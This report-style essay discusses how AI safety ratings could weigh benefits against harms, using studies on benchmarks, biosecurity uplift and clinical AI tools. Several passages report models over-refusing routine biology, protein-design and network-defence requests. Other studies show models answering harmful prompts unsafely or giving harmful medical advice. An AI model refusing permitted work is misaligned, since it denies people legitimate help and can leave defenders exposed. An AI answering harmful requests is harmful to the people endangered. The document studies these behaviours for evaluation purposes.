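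Existing safety tests aren't designed for this kind of estimate. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 of them in *How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* and found that 79% relied mainly or entirely on pass-or-fail rates. Only 36 distinguished between more and less serious harms, and only 14 of those gave a principled reason for the distinction. A 2% failure rate on a benchmark means the model failed on 2% of the prompts chosen for the test, not that it has a 2% chance of causing harm in use. Yu and colleagues calculate that two systems with similar benchmark scores can differ about tenfold in real risk, once one allows for how often people make dangerous requests.

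A net score that included catastrophes would therefore mostly reflect somebody's guess about *p*. Leaving catastrophes out would still amount to guessing that *p* is zero.

A safety minimum works better, because the rater can define it by things it can check. It might require that outside experts have spent a month trying and failing to get weapons instructions from the model, and that the company has shown it can shut the model down quickly. Passing wouldn't prove that the risk was below 1 in 100,000, and the rater shouldn't claim it did. But a company couldn't avoid the requirements by pointing to how useful its model was.

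### Who benefits and who is harmed

A's benefit of 80 might be a little time saved for each of eight million office workers. Its harm of 40 might be the money that fraudsters used the system to steal from four thousand pensioners, most of whom had never heard of it. Subtracting one number from the other treats the workers' gains as making up for the pensioners' losses, though the pensioners get none of the gains. Some people think this is acceptable if the total gain is large enough, while others would accept it only if somebody compensated the pensioners, and measuring the harm more accurately wouldn't settle the disagreement.

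A rater could avoid taking sides by reporting benefits and harms separately for customers, workers and people who never use the product. Schwartz and Waters (2026), in *Real-World AI Evaluation*, propose large trials of AI in ordinary use that would help show who consistently benefits and who takes on new risks. Most products have little evidence of this kind yet, so a rater could often say only who is likely to benefit and who is likely to take on new risks.

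### Refusing harmless requests

Safeguards reduce a model's benefits when they stop people from doing harmless things. Raters can measure part of this loss by giving a model requests that an ordinary professional might make and counting how many it refuses.

*BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 combinations of AI models and the software that runs them on 61 routine tasks adapted from published biology research and 46 fictional tasks with a hidden danger. In one fictional task, the user asks for help producing a protein, and only the attached file reveals that it is a toxin.

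The 16 combinations refused between 7% and 74% of the routine tasks and between 1% and 62% of the dangerous ones, and nearly all refused routine tasks more often. Most refusals came from the companies' automatic filters, which seemed to react to words such as "pathogen" before the model could examine the data. The team deliberately made the comparison hard for the filters by keeping obvious warning words out of the dangerous tasks, while the routine ones contained many. Even so, blocking most of a biologist's normal work is a real loss, and no current safety grade includes it.

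A model can refuse often without refusing the right requests. For *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) wrote 47 sets of three protein-design requests that differed mainly in how dangerous the target protein was. The 19 models they tested refused between 0.1% and 94.6% of the same prompts. The team also calculated Youden's J, which is roughly the share of high-risk requests a model refuses minus the share of harmless ones it refuses. A model scores 0 if it refuses everything or nothing. Grok 4.20 had the highest J, 0.787, but only the seventh-highest refusal rate.

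J depends on which requests the team labelled as high-risk. One of them is for a protein that binds to a bacterial toxin, which might help neutralise the toxin. Refusing that request could be a mistake, but it would raise a model's score.

In *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, Hasan and Biswas (2026) compared how often 21 models with downloadable weights refused harmless requests with how often they gave unsafe answers to harmful ones. The two rates had almost no correlation (−0.03). The table shows five of the models, with the last column calculated from the paper's results.

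| Model | Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests answered unsafely | Beaten on both counts by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.80% | 0.16% | None of these |
| Falcon-3-7B | 9.47% | 0.00% | None of these |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.26% | 29.71% | None of these |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.12% | 0.30% | Qwen, Falcon |
| Airavata-7B | 40.70% | 11.70% | Qwen, Falcon, Llama |

The plot shows that Airavata is a poor choice, since three of the other four models were both more helpful and safer. But no model in the table beats DeepSeek's on both measures, because DeepSeek's refused the fewest harmless requests, even though it answered nearly 30% of harmful ones unsafely. A rater who used only the plot would treat DeepSeek's model as a reasonable option, while one who first applied a safety minimum would exclude it.

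Small differences in the harm column aren't reliable, because the AI models that Hasan and Biswas used as judges agreed much less about which answers were harmful than about which were refusals. The averages also hide differences between groups of people. On another benchmark, Airavata answered 8.99% of harmful prompts about mental disability unsafely, while a newer Llama model refused 16.32% of harmless prompts that mentioned Jewish people.

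Refusals can make people less safe as well as less productive. In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) studied 2,390 requests that students sent to AI models while defending computer networks in a national competition. The models refused 12.2% of all requests and 43.8% of those about making systems harder to attack. They refused more often when students said they were authorised defenders, perhaps because attackers often make the same claim.

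The models in that study date from 2024, so the percentages may no longer apply. But when a model refuses to help a defender, an attacker with a less restrictive model gains an advantage. Even a rater that considers only risks could count this, since the safeguard creates the danger.

### Harm beyond what people can already do

The harm side of a rating needs a baseline. A model that repeats instructions anyone can find with a search engine adds less danger than one that explains something nobody has published. People call the added danger marginal risk. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, propose measuring it with an "uplift" ratio:

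U = how well people do with the AI ÷ how well they do without it

The people without AI still have ordinary tools such as web search. A ratio of 1 means the AI adds nothing, and a ratio of 5 means people do five times as well with it. If nobody can do the task without the AI and some people can with it, the ratio, U, is infinite, and Vaccaro and colleagues would scrutinize that case most closely. They also want researchers to test the AI on its own to see whether the person contributes anything.

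*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public laboratory trial of this kind. Over eight weeks, 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted tasks that together resembled the process of building a virus. Four of the 77 who could use AI models as well as the internet completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 who had only the internet (6.6%). That makes U about 0.79, but with so few successes the difference could easily be due to chance.

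The AI group did better at four of the five individual tasks. Combining the results, the team estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Vaccaro and colleagues give a fivefold improvement as an example of the smallest effect that would matter for safety, and the whole range is well below that. However, AI models have improved greatly since mid-2025, so the trial provides little evidence about the danger from current ones.

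Tasks done on a computer give very different results from the laboratory trial. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) describes a study in which 57 novices answered biology questions or wrote code. According to *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), AI made them 4.16 times as accurate. Both results can be true, because growing cells successfully takes more than knowing the right answer. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) advises against comparing such different studies directly. It recommends reporting uplift separately for different kinds of user, since a well-equipped state laboratory may gain proportionally less than a novice but do more damage with what it gains.

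Some developers use a rival's model as the baseline. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial that tested whether a new model, Beam, would help a novice plan a biological attack more than Kimi K3, an existing Chinese model, would. This comparison is sensible for a single release, because holding Beam back wouldn't stop anyone from using K3.

This reasoning causes trouble when every developer uses it. If each of five new models gives novices 20% more help than the one before, each developer can say its model adds little, but the fifth gives 1.2^5 ≈ 2.5 times as much help as the original baseline. A rater should therefore also compare each model with a fixed baseline, such as the internet without AI. The Beam trial was also too small to produce a statistically significant result, so its conclusion that neither model offers material help is weakly supported.

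### Measured gains

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) notes that whether "uplift", a gain in ability, is good or bad depends on who benefits and for what purpose. Researchers can therefore measure benefits with much the same kind of trial they use to measure harms.

Two studies of an AI tool in Kenya show how much the choice of which outcome to measure matters. Penda Health, a network of clinics around Nairobi, uses the tool to warn clinicians about possible mistakes. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, compared 39,849 patient visits with and without it. Independent doctors who reviewed the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had the tool. Several of the researchers worked at OpenAI, whose model the tool used, and most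 of the others worked at Penda.

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of an almost identical tool with 9,691 patients. Clinicians with the tool were more likely to write an appropriate treatment plan. But treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of their patients, compared with 2.0% of the other clinicians' patients. After adjusting for differences between clinics and clinicians, the team estimated that the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, with a plausible range from 45% lower to 8% higher. The tool may have helped patients a little, but the result is too uncertain to establish that it did.

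Both studies could be right, because many of the errors that clinicians avoided might never have harmed anyone. A rater would report a clear benefit if they counted errors, but no proven benefit if they counted failed treatments. Deaths and hospital stays would be even better measures, but they are rare in primary care, so a reduction in them can be nearly as hard to measure as a rare harm. Agweyu and colleagues cite a calculation that a trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect modest differences in deaths or hospital stays.

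Satisfaction is easier to measure but can mislead. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) reports a field experiment in which the online retailer Alibaba gave its customer service staff an AI assistant. Service became faster and customers gave higher ratings, but they had to try again about as often as before. The timing of the measurement also matters. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, found that students who studied a topic with AI did better on a test taken without it, and that a smaller gain remained a week later. The gain lasted for students who used AI as a tutor but faded for those who had it write their essays.

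Researchers can also count benefits and harms in the same set of cases. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* reports on an AI tool used in 16 Kenyan clinics in 2024. Doctors reviewed 1,469 records. The tool gave actively harmful advice in 115 cases (7.8%), and 67 of those recommendations ended up in the final notes. In 118 cases (8.0%), a risk in the clinician's first notes was gone by the final version.

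A rater could report a net score of 3 (118 − 115), or 51 (118 − 67) if it counted only harmful advice that reached the final notes. Neither figure reflects how serious the cases were. The separate counts are more useful, partly because they suggest that clinicians need more help spotting bad advice.

Each of these studies covers one use of AI, but a general-purpose model has thousands. Nobody could run a trial for every use, so a rater can't yet give a whole model a credible benefit score like the 80 and 50 in the example. The rater could instead report what researchers have found about particular uses, and check the claims that companies advertise most.

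### What existing guidance asks for

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) is voluntary guidance for organisations that build or use AI. NIST asks them to document a system's potential benefits and estimate the likelihood and size of its good and bad effects. They should consider costs and benefits, among other things, when deciding whether to deploy it. NIST lets each organisation decide how much risk to accept, but says that if severe harms are already happening or "catastrophic risks are present", development and deployment should stop until the organisation can manage the risks.

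This is close to setting a safety minimum and then weighing benefits. But the framework doesn't specify how likely a catastrophe has to be before the risk counts as "present", so two companies could follow it in good faith and reach opposite decisions about the same model. NIST is revising the framework, according to the agency's *AI Risk Management Framework* page.

ISO/IEC 42005, an international standard for AI impact assessments published in 2025, covers both benefits and harms to people and society. Like NIST's framework, it mainly describes a process and leaves the organisation to weigh the benefits against the harms.

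The EU's Code of Practice focuses on whether a model's systemic risks are acceptable. It encourages developers to find safeguards that preserve useful abilities, such as ones that reduce biological risks without unduly limiting medical research, but it doesn't require them to measure the benefits. *Foundations for Risk Assessment of AI in Protecting Fundamental Rights* (2025) raises a related concern about the EU's AI Act, which classes systems as high-risk according to their intended use. This may settle the balance between benefits and harms before anyone has examined a particular system. The paper proposes first estimating the size of the risk, then weighing it against the benefits.

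Developers' own frameworks mostly set out which dangerous abilities require stronger safeguards, but many also refer to marginal risk. Vaccaro and colleagues quote OpenAI's promise to track whether its models give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" with biological threats, and a similar promise from Anthropic, but they found that companies test this in ways that outsiders can't compare. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allows the company to relax its requirements if a rival releases a similarly dangerous system without comparable safeguards, provided OpenAI first judges that doing so wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Here too, risk could ratchet up as each company treats the last one's release as the new baseline.

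### Should a safety rater count benefits at all?

Raters have good arguments for leaving benefits out. Companies already earn money by being useful. If a coding assistant saves an engineer two hours a day, the engineer's employer will pay for it without a rater's encouragement. But if a fraudster uses a voice-cloning tool to steal someone's savings, the toolmaker doesn't lose a sale, because the victim was never its customer. *AI Harmonics* (2025) argues that existing risk frameworks mostly serve AI providers and the businesses that adopt their products, and overlook the people AI harms. If so, raters with small budgets should spend them on assessing harms to outsiders, which companies have the least reason to count.

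Most claims about benefits also come from the companies. They hold the data on how people use their products, choose which customers to study, and can withhold disappointing results. If a rating gave points for benefits, a company could raise its score through marketing alone.

These arguments are strong against mixing benefits into a safety grade, but weaker against reporting benefits separately. Markets reward only the benefits that buyers notice and can afford. The AI in the Kenyan trial cost about four cents per patient, so even a large improvement in health would have earned its developer very little. Buyers can also be wrong about what helps them, as Alibaba's customers may have been. Outsiders can gain from AI as well as lose from it. For example, a hospital's patients benefit when AI helps protect its network.

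Companies make most of the claims, which is a reason for someone else to check them. Readers who knew only the study that OpenAI co-wrote would probably expect patients to recover more often, but the later trial gives a more cautious picture. Without running such trials itself, a rater could list the benefits a company claims and mark which ones researchers with no stake in the company have confirmed. Most would start out unconfirmed, which buyers and officials would find useful to know.

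The easiest thing to add to a rating is how often safeguards block harmless requests. Evaluators already test whether models refuse dangerous requests, and they could include harmless ones in the same tests and publish both refusal rates next to the safety grade. Companies would then get some credit for making their safeguards more precise, and a company couldn't look safe just by refusing everything.

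A safety minimum is harder to introduce, because someone has to choose the level, and a rater's funders could push for a higher or lower one. If the minimum determines which models companies may release, an elected government has a better claim to set it than a private rater. Raters could then report which companies meet it, and anyone who thought the standard was wrong would know the government was responsible for it.
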